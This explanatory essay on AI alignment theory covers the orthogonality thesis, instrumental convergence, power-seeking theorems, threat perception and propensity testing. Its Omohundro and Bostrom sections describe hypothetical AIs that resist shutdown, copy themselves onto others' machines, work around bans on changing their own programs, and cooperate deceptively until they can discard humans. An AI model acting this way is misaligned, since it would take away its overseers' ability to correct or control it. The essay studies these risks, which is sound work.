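Häggström doubts that all three claims hold, but he does not rule it out. He concludes that this possibility lowers the risk from superintelligence but does not remove it.

### Do intelligence and values develop together?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that intelligence and values cannot be separated in real minds in the way the thesis supposes. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, the taste serves as both a judgement that the berry is bad and a prediction that it will cause illness. Natural selection produced thousands of such mechanisms, so animals' knowledge and values developed together.

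Values also help a mind decide what to ignore. If a chess player has 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible games. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible forms. No computer could check them all, so an intelligent system needs a sense of what is relevant. Heylighen thinks a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would lack this sense, and so could never finish listing the obstacles to its plan, such as termites, sunspots and nesting birds.

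Heylighen is right that intelligence needs shortcuts, but they don't have to be moral ones. Chess programs pick out promising moves without examining every possible game, and they beat the best humans while working only towards winning. A paperclip maker would similarly need a good sense of what matters for making paperclips. It wouldn't have to foresee every obstacle, just as an army doesn't have to. Heylighen himself mentions the wars, coups and poisonings in human history, and the people who carried them out had minds whose intelligence and values had evolved together.

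His argument is more persuasive about one particular kind of AI, the language model, because language models learn from human writing.

### Would single-mindedness be stupid?

A simpler objection is that turning people into paperclips would be idiotic. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* reproduces the psychologist Steven Pinker's argument that a system that pursues one goal and is oblivious to all others is "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would build one and give it power.

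Whether to call the system stupid is partly a choice of words. If intelligence includes having sensible goals, then the paperclip maker is not intelligent, but it could still be very good at making paperclips and at stopping anyone who interfered. Pinker's own essay explains reasoning as the transformation of knowledge, and separately explains purpose as control guided by the difference between the current state and a goal state. That account does not limit what the goal state can be. His point about society is harder to dismiss, because nobody would deliberately build such a machine, but people could build one by accident if they did not understand what they had built.

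Loosemore (2014) develops the objection further in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. He criticizes a story in which a superintelligence programmed to make humans happy decides to rewire their brains so that they are happiest sitting in jars. Loosemore writes that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed this. The researcher Bill Hibbard objected similarly to Yudkowsky's example of an AI that learns to value smiling faces and fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard thought it absurd that an AI could be intelligent enough to control a galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

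Yudkowsky replied that the code determines the machine's preferences, and that people like Hibbard imagine a ghost in the machine that reads the code and corrects the programmers' mistakes. If the code ranks smileys highly, the machine can know that they are not faces and make them anyway.

Loosemore suggests adding code that makes the machine check its plans with the programmers. Yudkowsky had considered this and worried that the machine might rewire the programmers' brains to make them approve. Loosemore asks why it would do so before consulting them, since the code was meant to make it consult them first. He also argues that any intelligent machine would know that its reasoning could go wrong. If its makers told it that the plan for the jars came from a design error, the story would make sense only if the machine replied, "I don't care."

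### Knowing what people want and caring about it

But "I don't care" is the reply that defenders of the thesis have in mind. When the makers protest, the machine learns that they wanted a different result. It has made an error by their standards but not by its own. Knowing that its reasoning is fallible gives it grounds to check its facts, but the protest gives it a reason to change course only if it already cares about what its makers intended.

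People often know things without caring about them. A con artist may understand a victim's hopes better than the victim's friends do, and use that understanding to steal. Many people know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, yet use contraception without feeling that they have made a mistake.

Understanding what people want is an ability, so it should improve as machines become more intelligent. Caring about what they want is a matter of motive. A system's chance of doing something depends on both its ability and its motive, and better understanding increases its ability but may not change its motive.

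Better understanding still makes it easier to give a machine a good aim. If engineers can get the machine to care about what people mean, they do not have to write down everything people value, because a machine that understands people well can fill in the details. Loosemore is right that a machine with this aim would take its makers' objections seriously. But its makers have to give it that aim first, when it may still be too limited to understand fully what they are asking for. If they get the aim wrong, the machine will correct it after coming to understand the mistake only if its existing aims give it a reason to.

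### What training on human text changes

Engineers train a language model to predict the next word in billions of documents that people wrote. Companies then adjust its answers using people's ratings. Bostrom's two methods of prediction each apply only in part to such a model, because it isn't a copy of anyone's brain and its designers didn't write out its aims. It may inherit something from the people whose writing it learns from.

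Heylighen thinks a language model inherits the values of the people whose writing it learns from, along with their knowledge. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost always continue with something like "morally wrong", because that is what people usually write. If someone asked it to design the best possible paperclip factory, it would not suggest using human flesh as a raw material, because the idea is so far from common sense. Each step of its plan would have to be plausible by ordinary human standards, as well as serving the final goal.

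*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly notes that language models understand morality well and so are much less prone to exploit a badly worded goal. It also predicts that they will misapply their goals less often as they encounter a wider range of situations.

Language models differ from the machines that Bostrom and Yudkowsky first described. In 2012, Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. Something like the reverse may now be true of language models, at least in the text they produce. They also resemble the design Loosemore preferred, in which many weak influences combine to produce each decision, more than the rigid logical machines he criticised. Loosemore cited people as about seven billion working examples of his preferred design, though some people use their intelligence to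 cheat others.

Human writing contains more than good advice, however. Heylighen considers criminal plans highly unlikely to appear in it, but novels and news reports are full of murders, and a model that predicts such text well must be able to continue either a villain's speech or a hero's, depending on the opening words. Heylighen accepts that companies need extra training to make models refuse harmful requests, which would be unnecessary if learning from human writing were enough to produce good conduct. He also accepts that users can sometimes get around this training, and he worries that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss.

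Chang also warns that a model may learn patterns of reasoning that look wise but fail in situations unlike its training. He notes that flattery and unsafe use of tools have persisted even as models have become much more capable. Training on human text therefore gives some reason to expect human-like aims, but it does not settle which ones a model will follow, and later training can change the model's behavior again.

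### What SciFi-Benchmark measured

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) think their results with a language model in *SciFi-Benchmark* challenge the orthogonality thesis. They used a model to recall moments in 824 works, mostly science fiction, where a robot or AI made an important decision. The model described each situation, what the machine did, and some better and worse alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers.

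For the main test, Sermanet and colleagues took 51 questions from six works, including *The Terminator*, *WALL-E* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Three people labelled the 264 answers as desirable, undesirable or neutral, and agreed completely on 189. The researchers had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether each answer was desirable. In other runs, they gave it a list of rules, called a "constitution", and asked whether each answer broke the rules. They also repeated the test after telling the model to swap its understanding of good and bad.

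| What they compared with the human labels | Agreement under normal instructions | Agreement when told to swap good and bad |
|---|---|---|
| What the machines did in the original works | 21.2% | Does not apply |
| Random answers | 52.4% | 51.3% |
| Gemini without a constitution | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Gemini with an amended version of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| Gemini with a generated constitution of 128 rules | 91.5% | 92.3% |

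Gemini's judgments matched the human labels on about 150 of the 189 answers without a constitution, and on about 181 with the amended Three Laws. Some of that improvement may come from the change in the question, since judging whether an answer breaks a rule is easier than judging whether it is desirable. That may also explain why the long constitution still worked so well when the model had to swap good and bad, since a model can check whether a robot has left a fenced area without any idea of goodness.

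The comparison with fiction is less informative because the machines in the stories took actions, while Gemini only judged descriptions of actions. Writers also need machines to make bad decisions, because a story may have no plot if the robot behaves sensibly.

Sermanet and colleagues argue that a machine with broad intelligence will naturally acquire common sense, so it is unlikely to misunderstand an instruction to make paperclips as badly as the paperclip story requires. Their results support this, since they tried to trick the model by rewording the scenario and failed. But the paperclip maker in Bostrom's argument can know exactly what its makers meant and still aim to make paperclips. One well-behaved model also could not refute a claim about which minds are possible, though it could be evidence about which ones people are likely to build.

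The test in which good and bad changed places fits the orthogonality thesis rather well. Random answers would match the human labels about half the time. Gemini without a constitution matched them only 23.3% of the time, so it gave the opposite answer in about three-quarters of cases. It could do this so consistently only because it could predict people's answers. The result shows that the same knowledge of human judgments can be used to apply opposite standards, though it is no sign of bad aims, since Gemini was presumably just following instructions.

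Sermanet and colleagues also acknowledge that three raters are a small group, that the answers on which all three agreed are probably the easier ones, and that Gemini already knew the stories. They warn that an AI might hide its true goals. The benchmark is therefore useful for finding models that do not know what people would approve of, but a model that knew and cared only about paperclips could still get every answer right.

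## When is ability evidence of intent?

Greater intelligence guarantees neither good aims nor bad ones. Several well-known critics think that people who fear AI have forgotten this. They think the fear rests on wrongly inferring that if a superintelligence could take over the world, it would want to.

### The critics' case

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, made this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They argue that intelligence provides the means to reach a goal but "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". Intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain status and reproduce, so we confuse being clever with wanting to be in charge. They think this is the only reason it seems natural when films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* assume that a clever enough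 computer will do whatever it must to survive. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection gave them one, and AI systems never went through natural selection.

Other species offer some evidence that intelligence does not necessarily bring a desire to dominate. Female Asian elephants are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance. Zador and LeCun suggest that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They add that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

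Pinker had made much the same case in 2018, in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*. He called the fear of a robot takeover a "confusion of intelligence with motivation", and compared it to worrying that jets, because they fly better than eagles, will swoop down and seize our cattle. He argued that human reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals because natural selection is competitive. A machine designed by people could just as easily think like the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for humans to eat. Pinker repeated the argument in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, whose introduction quotes his complaint that stories of AI disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

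In a February 2026 talk, LeCun still held that machines would want domination only if people hardwired it into them, adding, "Of course, we won't do that" (ThePrint, *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence*, 2026). He expects superintelligence to arrive, though not through language models, so his argument doesn't depend on machines staying weak. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he has no doubt that machines will one day match humans in every domain.

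### The same argument applied to kindness

Put step by step, the critics argue as follows:

- Intelligence is the ability to reach goals, whatever they are.
- The human urge to dominate came from natural selection, not from intelligence.
- AI systems did not go through natural selection.
- So their intelligence gives no reason to expect them to want to dominate people.

This is a good argument, and it corrects the pessimistic form of the giant cheesecake fallacy. But natural selection also gave humans parental love, sympathy and a sense of fairness. The argument therefore works equally well with "help" in place of "dominate" in the list, and an AI's intelligence gives no reason to expect kindness either.

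Zador and LeCun nevertheless confidently predict that even in the worst case the robots "will remain under our command". Nothing in their argument supports this. Pinker's shmoo example has the same problem, because "just as easily" is a claim about how likely different motives are, which does not follow from separating intelligence from motive. Bostrom starts from the same separation and concludes more cautiously that people cannot simply assume a superintelligence would have benevolent concern for others.

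The critics have some evidence about a machine's motives, because engineers will choose its goals. Pinker expects them to develop AI gradually, test it before using it, and keep adjusting it for safety, as they do with other technology. This evidence is relevant, but the dispute then becomes how well engineers can set a machine's goals and check that they have succeeded.

Pinker's charge that a single-minded machine would be stupid does not settle that dispute. In one of the stories he rejects, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. Such a machine can only balance the goals it has, however good it is at balancing them. If keeping people alive is not one of those goals, it has no reason to weigh their lives against the water level.

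### Why harm needs no hatred

People who worry about AI can argue that power is useful for almost any purpose, without assuming that machines have an instinct for domination. Similarly, most people want some money because it helps them get other things, though few want it for its own sake.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) applied this idea to machines. Omohundro used "drives" to mean tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", whatever the system's design. In a conference talk that March, published the next year as *AGI-08 Talk*, he explained them with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He assumes that the robot is powerful and picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal.

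1. If somebody switches the robot off, it will play no more chess. It therefore has a reason to stop them.
2. More computing power and energy would help it play, and its goal gives it no reason to care who owns them. It therefore has a reason to break into other machines and copy itself onto them.
3. A better version of its own program would improve every future game. If its makers forbid it to change its program, it can treat the ban as one more problem to solve, perhaps by building a separate program that does the forbidden work.
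4. If it stopped caring about chess, it would play less, so it has a reason to protect its goal from interference.

The robot would behave, he said, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". It would not hate anyone.

Omohundro also argued that powerful AIs would make themselves more consistent. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, using up fuel without being better off. Rivals could exploit such flaws, so a machine able to inspect itself would try to remove them. This step is weaker than the others because, as Bostrom points out, an agent that nobody tries to exploit loses little by being slightly inconsistent and saves the effort of correcting itself.

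Bostrom called the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. Some means would raise the chance of success across a wide range of final aims and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He discusses five such means and gives conditions under which each might not be worth pursuing. A machine whose only final aim is to calculate pi can illustrate them.

| Means | How it would help to calculate pi | When the machine might not bother |
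|---|---|---|
| Survival | A machine that still exists can calculate more digits | A copy with the same aim would carry on the work |
| Keeping the same aim | A machine that lost interest in pi would stop | Storing a rarely used part of its aims costs more than it is worth |
| Greater intelligence | It would find better methods | It can get reliable expert advice instead |
| Better technology | Faster computers produce more digits | Development costs more than it would gain |
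| Resources | Matter and energy can become more computers | It cannot yet turn them into anything useful, or equally powerful rivals already hold them |

Even a machine with a modest aim might keep using more resources. If its aim were to make exactly 32 paperclips, it could make them, count them again to check for mistakes, then build better instruments and count once more. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but if using resources had no downside for the machine and it had nothing better to do, it would have no reason to stop. Humans could get in its way, and Bostrom notes that, whether or not they are a threat, "they certainly constitute physical resources".

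He also warns against trusting a machine just because it has been useful so far. The pi machine might cooperate with people for as long as that produced the most digits. If it could later produce more by getting rid of them, its behaviour would change at once, although its aim had stayed the same.

This answers LeCun's claim that machines will want domination only if people hardwire that desire into them. A machine could seek control without it. The design LeCun favours is close to the kind of system Omohundro had in mind. In the interview with Manyika, he describes an AI with a model of how the world responds to actions. A person specifies a target state, and the system searches for a sequence of actions that leads there. LeCun thinks such systems will be easier to control than language models, and stating the target openly should help. But a system that searches widely enough for ways to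 reach its target could find that some of the best involve taking control of something.

### Useful, pursued, or pursued at any cost

That power is useful does not mean an agent will seize it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that people who fear AI often run together three claims of very different strength:

- Power would help with a wide range of aims.
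- A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad agrees that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want some power, far fewer would do serious harm to get it, and hardly anyone sets out to rule the world. He thinks this is partly because most people do not expect to succeed, and partly because ruling the world does not appeal to them.

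The bank example shows that agents with several aims do not pursue everything that would be useful for one of them. It is less reassuring about the chess robot, which has no other aims to hold it back. What an agent will do to get power therefore depends on its final aims, although instrumental convergence seemed to let us predict this without knowing them. The thesis still changes which aims count as dangerous, because an AI that wants something harmless can be dangerous if it cares too little about people.

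### What the theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to replace these stories with mathematics. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies simple model worlds in which an agent moves between a limited number of states. A reward function gives each state a score, and an optimal agent takes the route that earns the most. The paper measures an agent's power in a state by how well it could do from there, averaged across many reward functions.

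Suppose each state's score is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is switched off stays in one state forever, so on average it scores 1/2. An agent free to settle in the better of two states averages 2/3. More generally, with *n* states to choose from:

power = *n* ÷ (*n* + 1)

Nine choices would therefore give 0.9. Having more options means having more power, even though nobody has said what the agent wants.

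A simple example shows why most agents in such worlds avoid being switched off. Imagine that a far-sighted agent can choose one of ten states in which to stay permanently, each with a different score, and that one of these states is "switched off". If we assign the scores at random, "switched off" gets the highest score one time in ten. The other nine times, the agent does best by staying on. Turner and colleagues prove general results of this kind, which hold whatever set of scores you begin with. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions would therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

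This undermines part of Zador and LeCun's case, because these agents avoid being switched off without any survival instinct. But the results cover only perfect decision-makers in small, fully visible worlds. Turner and colleagues present the most important claim as a conjecture, which is that such agents would gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They also say they do not yet understand when seeking power leads an agent to take it from others.

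Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* later extended the results to agents that are not optimal, including some that learn from experience. Turner came to think that the focus on perfect decision-makers had been misleading, though he still likes the theorems.

Thorstad objects to the counting by replacing the single "switched off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it offers more options than the rest of the world, so the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Engineers could then make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd, it is because a sensible agent would see that all those states are much the same, which means the number of states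 is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by shuffling the scores they give their options. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the numbers would produce an agent who prefers robbery. If blackmail and murder were added to the list, most ways of shuffling the numbers would favour a crime. None of this makes Thorstad any more likely to commit one, because his upbringing did not set his values at random. Training does not set an AI's values at random either, although it may still get them wrong.

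Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown is very different from wanting to rule. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. But Gallow thinks that disempowering humanity could close some options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes from these criticisms that nobody had yet produced a satisfactory general version of the claim, or a formal argument for it. He then tries to supply both. He models agents that have randomly chosen final aims, with no outcome favoured in advance, and that choose whatever gives them the best result on average. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes.

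If one choice leaves open everything that another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to take the first. If that choice widens what the agent can do in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to take it. Tarsney thinks this covers much of what Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind. An agent that survives can usually bring about whatever would have happened without it, and more. Free information also never narrows an agent's options, a point connected to a theorem I. J. Good proved in the 1960s.

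Real choices usually give an agent some options and take away others. For such choices, Tarsney proves that no ranking of situations by power can always predict what a random agent will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One choice lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving an equal chance of the other three. Another lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

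| Agent | Average result if it rules one out | Average result if it raises one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1, and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

When one option gives an agent more power to avoid the worst outcomes and another gives it more power to secure the best, neither option is simply more powerful. The agent will prefer the first if it is easy to please and the second if it is hard to please, so predicting its choice requires knowing something about its aims.

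The uncertainty shrinks as an agent gets closer to absolute power. Whatever its aims, an agent that could bring about any outcome it liked would do at least as well as in any other position. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be more useful for predicting the behavior of an AI with a good chance of near-absolute power than of one with many rivals, where grabbing power involves risks and sacrifices. Even with a good chance of success, an AI might not seize power, because it might already expect an excellent result without the risk or might dislike seizing power in itself. Tarsney does not claim that the aims of real AIs will be anything like random.

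Ability is therefore connected to intent in a way the critics miss. It can make seizing power a better plan for the aims a system already has, though it does not give the system bad final aims. If a weak machine and a strong one both had the goal of calculating pi, only the strong one would have any reason to consider taking over the planet to do it.

### How states judge each other's intentions

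Governments have long faced a version of this problem, since they can count a rival's tanks more easily than they can read its leaders' minds. In *Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma* (1958), the political scientist J. David Singer proposed a simple formula:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Because the formula multiplies the two estimates, a rival seems harmless if either is zero. Britain's nuclear weapons could destroy American cities, but American leaders do not worry about them. The earlier calculation of how likely a system is to use an ability has the same form, but Singer's formula describes what governments perceive, and their perceptions may be wrong.

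Governments are especially likely to misjudge a threat if they use capability to estimate intent. If a rival doubles its forces, a government might conclude that the rival is also twice as hostile. When it multiplies capability by intent, its estimate of the threat quadruples, though it has learned only that the rival's forces doubled. If it then builds up its own forces, the rival can make the same mistake.

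But weapons do sometimes reveal what their owner wants. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis argued that this depends on whether arms for defence look different from arms for attack. It also matters which of the two has the advantage in war.

| | Defensive arms look different | Defensive and offensive arms look alike |
|---|---|---|
| Defence has the advantage | The safest case, since peaceful states can protect themselves and show that they are peaceful | States may alarm one another, but can often be secure without threatening anyone |
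| Attack has the advantage | Aggression may pay, but preparing for it gives a warning | The most dangerous case, since even peaceful states have a reason to strike first |

A state cannot invade anyone with a fortress, so spending money on fortresses is some evidence of peaceful intentions. Weapons are often harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles can support an attack, even though they sound purely defensive. Jervis pointed out that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to protect its advancing troops.

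Most of a superintelligence's abilities would be more like the missiles than the fortress, because they could serve good or harmful goals. An AI that understands viruses well enough to design a vaccine may also be able to design a dangerous virus, and one that can find security flaws could repair or exploit them. Instrumental convergence makes intent even harder to infer, because friendly and unfriendly systems would both have uses for money, computers and information.

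A government chooses and pays for its army's weapons, so they can be evidence of its plans. But an AI gets most of its abilities from a company that trained it to be useful to millions of customers, so those abilities are better evidence of what the company wanted than of what the AI wants. An ability that the AI made an effort to acquire without being asked would be stronger evidence of its intent.

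Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) examines what governments rely on to judge a rival's intentions. It uses some 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to compare British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War with the Carter and Reagan administrations' views of the Soviet Union. Intelligence services tended to judge intentions from the rival's military forces, which they had spent years learning to measure. Political leaders tended to rely on their own theories and on vivid impressions, especially from meeting the other side in person. They sometimes ignored actions that required sacrifices from the rival and so should have been better evidence of its intentions.

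Personal impressions of a leader's intentions can mislead. Neville Chamberlain came away from his first meeting with Hitler in 1938 believing that he could rely on Hitler's word, while Ronald Reagan's growing trust in Mikhail Gorbachev turned out much better. Similarly, users may trust an AI model because it is charming, but companies train models to give answers that people like, so a model with bad aims could be charming too. Researchers, meanwhile, can score a model's abilities more easily than its aims, and may end up treating the scores as evidence of danger.

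### Working out how much an ability proves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows when an ability should change our minds. It is easiest to use with odds:

new odds of hostility = old odds × (chance of the evidence if hostile ÷ chance of the evidence if friendly)

Here "hostile" means having aims that would lead a system to do serious harm, with or without hatred. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that a system is hostile, which is odds of 1 to 19. You then learn that it can write very persuasive prose. If hostile and friendly systems are equally likely to have this ability, the ratio of those likelihoods is 1, so your estimate should stay at 5%.

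Suppose a system has an ability that is eight times as likely in a hostile system as in a friendly one, such as a well-practised method of copying itself past its owner's security unnoticed. If the odds that it was hostile were 1 to 19 before we learned this, they are now 8 to 19, a probability of about 30%. With the same starting odds, a thousand imaginary systems would include 50 hostile ones and 950 friendly ones. If 80% of the hostile systems and 10% of the friendly ones have the ability, then 40 hostile systems and 95 friendly ones have it, so about 30% of the systems with the ability are hostile.

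| | Hostile | Friendly | Share that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Systems with the ability | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Systems without it | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |

Despite the 80% figure, most systems with the ability are friendly, because there were so many more friendly systems to begin with. How strongly we should suspect hostility depends as much on our initial suspicion as on the evidence. The same discovery would raise an initial suspicion of 0.1% to only about 0.8%, but would raise one of 50% to 89%.

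All these figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to find because we have no large group of superintelligences with known aims to study. The rule still helps us judge which kinds of evidence deserve attention. A long list of frightening abilities, for example, may add very little. Two independent discoveries, each eight times as likely in a hostile system as in one that isn't hostile, would raise the 5% suspicion to 77%. But if both abilities come from being good at programming, the second discovery adds almost nothing. A superintelligence would by definition be good at nearly everything, so learning that it could do one more dangerous thing should barely change our view of its aims.

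How a system gets what it needs can be better evidence of its intent than what it gets. A friendly AI working on a cancer treatment might well want more computers, so wanting them is weak evidence of hostility. But a friendly system would be more likely than a hostile one to ask its owners for them instead of taking them in secret.

Good behaviour can be weak evidence too. Pinker remarked in Popular Science that none of the AI programs of the time had tried to take over the lab. But a program that can only caption photographs would not take over a lab whatever its aims, so its failure to try proves almost nothing about them. Cooperation from Bostrom's pi machine would also prove almost nothing if the machine were clever enough to cooperate until it no longer needed to. Restraint is the strongest evidence when a system has had a real opportunity to do harm and believed that it could succeed.

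### Taking precautions without assuming the worst

A bank can require two employees to open its vault without accusing either of theft. Most of its staff are surely honest, but the vault contains enough money to make the rule worthwhile. People can likewise take precautions against an AI without concluding that it is hostile.

How suspicious they need to be depends on what the precaution costs and how much harm it would prevent:

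a precaution is worth taking if chance of hostility > cost of the precaution ÷ harm it would prevent

Suppose a hostile system would do 1,000 units of harm, and a safeguard would prevent all of it at a loss of 20 units. The safeguard is worth having if the chance of hostility is above 2%, so a 5% suspicion is enough, even though the system is probably friendly. Giving up the system altogether might mean losing 200 units of good, which would be worthwhile only if the chance of hostility were above 20%. At a 5% suspicion, it is therefore better to use the system with the safeguard. If the suspicion rose to 30% and people could not trust the safeguard, it would be better to give the system up.

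High stakes lower the amount of evidence needed to act, but they do not make hostility more likely. People confuse the two when they argue that a superintelligence is probably hostile because the consequences would be terrible, or when they oppose every safeguard because nobody has proved hostile intent. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about, so the exact figure hardly matters for deciding whether to worry. He would rather know how likely such an agent is to seek power when it has only a small chance of success and failure would have severe consequences for it.

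Precautions can also do harm. Jervis's peaceful states frighten their neighbours by arming for defence, and a government that raced to build a superintelligence to protect itself from a rival's could do the same. Thorstad adds that money and political attention spent on AI takeover can't go to poverty, global health or climate change, so he wants the arguments for the danger to be as strong as the response. This is a serious objection to measures that sacrifice a lot, such as abandoning a useful technology, but a much weaker one to measures that sacrifice little, such as keeping a new model off the internet until people have tested it.

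## What do tests of today's AI systems show about ability and use?

Nobody has a superintelligence to test, but tests of existing AI systems show that a model's ability often does not determine how well it behaves. Training and instructions can greatly change what a model does with the abilities it has. In September 2026, OpenAI withheld a model meant for harder tasks after it behaved worse than its predecessor in safety tests.

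### Testing what a model can do and what it tends to do

To measure the best a model can do, testers encourage it to try, often allow several attempts, and remove anything that might hold it back. When NIST, the US standards agency, compared the Chinese model Kimi K3 with American models, it switched off the American models' safeguards. A refusal would not have shown how well they could write exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws).

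Tests of propensity measure what a model tends to do when it is able to respond in more than one way. They need easy questions, because a wrong answer to a hard question may come from a lack of ability.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use a different formula for each. The one for ability is standard in psychological testing:

chance of success = S(*a* × (ability − difficulty)), where S(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

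S turns any number into a probability. The chance of success always rises with ability, and *a* controls how sharply. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If *a* is 1, a model one point above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and one three points above succeeds 95% of the time.

More of a propensity may not. A model can be too cautious or too reckless, so each question has a band of levels that lead to the right answer:

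chance of success = *A* × S(*a* × (propensity − lower limit)) × S(*a* × (upper limit − propensity))

The first S is small when the model has too little of the propensity, and the second is small when it has too much. *A* scales the result so that the chance reaches 100% in the middle of the band. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also make the curve steeper for narrow bands by replacing *a* with *a* + e^(1/*r*) − 1, where *r* is half the band's width. If more of the propensity never did harm, the upper limit would be infinite and the formula would become the one for ability.

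Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second is best. A timid model takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500. On a scale where higher numbers mean more aversion to risk, they put the band between −3 and 1. With *a* at 1, the formula gives these results:

| Risk aversion | Chance of choosing correctly |
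|---|---|
| −3 | 54% |
| −1 | 100% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 54% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 4% |

A model can be quite risk-seeking and still answer this question correctly, because the $500 gamble is a poor one, but slightly too much caution leads to a wrong answer. The band covers the behavior that the task rewards, which is not always good conduct. As Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out, a model that communicates well but rarely manipulates people may do worse at persuasion.

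### What the measurements found

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested twelve models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. The other ten came from six families (Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen, Nemotron and versions of DeepSeek-R1). The researchers measured four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and giving opinions on things one knows nothing about (ultracrepidarianism). They tested each propensity with about 250 easy questions, each with three options. They ran every model first without special instructions, then with instructions that pushed it towards each of seven levels of the propensity, from −3 to 3.

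Most models shifted their propensities as instructed. The correlation between the level requested and the level measured was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. Sociability was the exception, with only four of the twelve models reaching 0.9. The models also differed when they weren't instructed to shift. Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk aversion, close to the reckless end of the scale, while Gemma 3 was almost neutral at −0.20.

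The researchers then checked whether propensities help predict a model's mistakes. They used 360 questions, and half had no answer in the accompanying text, so a model did well on those only if it admitted that it couldn't answer. The researchers rated each question on 18 abilities it required and on the propensities it called for. A program used these ratings to predict which questions a model would get right. The program's score was the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction would give 1.

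With the ability ratings alone, the program averaged between 0.67 and 0.69, depending on how the researchers had instructed the models. Adding the rating for ultracrepidarianism raised these averages by a little under 0.02. On six existing sets of questions, including law school and civil service exams, adding propensities raised the score by 0.019 on sets the program had not trained on, but by only 0.0015 on sets it had trained on, which is too small a gain to distinguish from luck.

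These modest gains show that propensity carries some information that ability does not, but exam questions leave little room for a model's tendencies to matter. A model that controls a company's computers for ten hours has many more chances to be reckless, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in such long tasks.

In October 2026, a team with some of the same members published a much larger set of tests. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides 8,376 questions covering 28 propensities. Some of these, such as altruism, the need for power, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, are closer to the worries about superintelligence than a liking for red is. In one example, an AI surgeon urgently needs a patient's heart rate from an AI anaesthetist, which can either share the data or protect its independence and let the patient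 die. Only a strong bias against cooperation would lead the anaesthetist to refuse.

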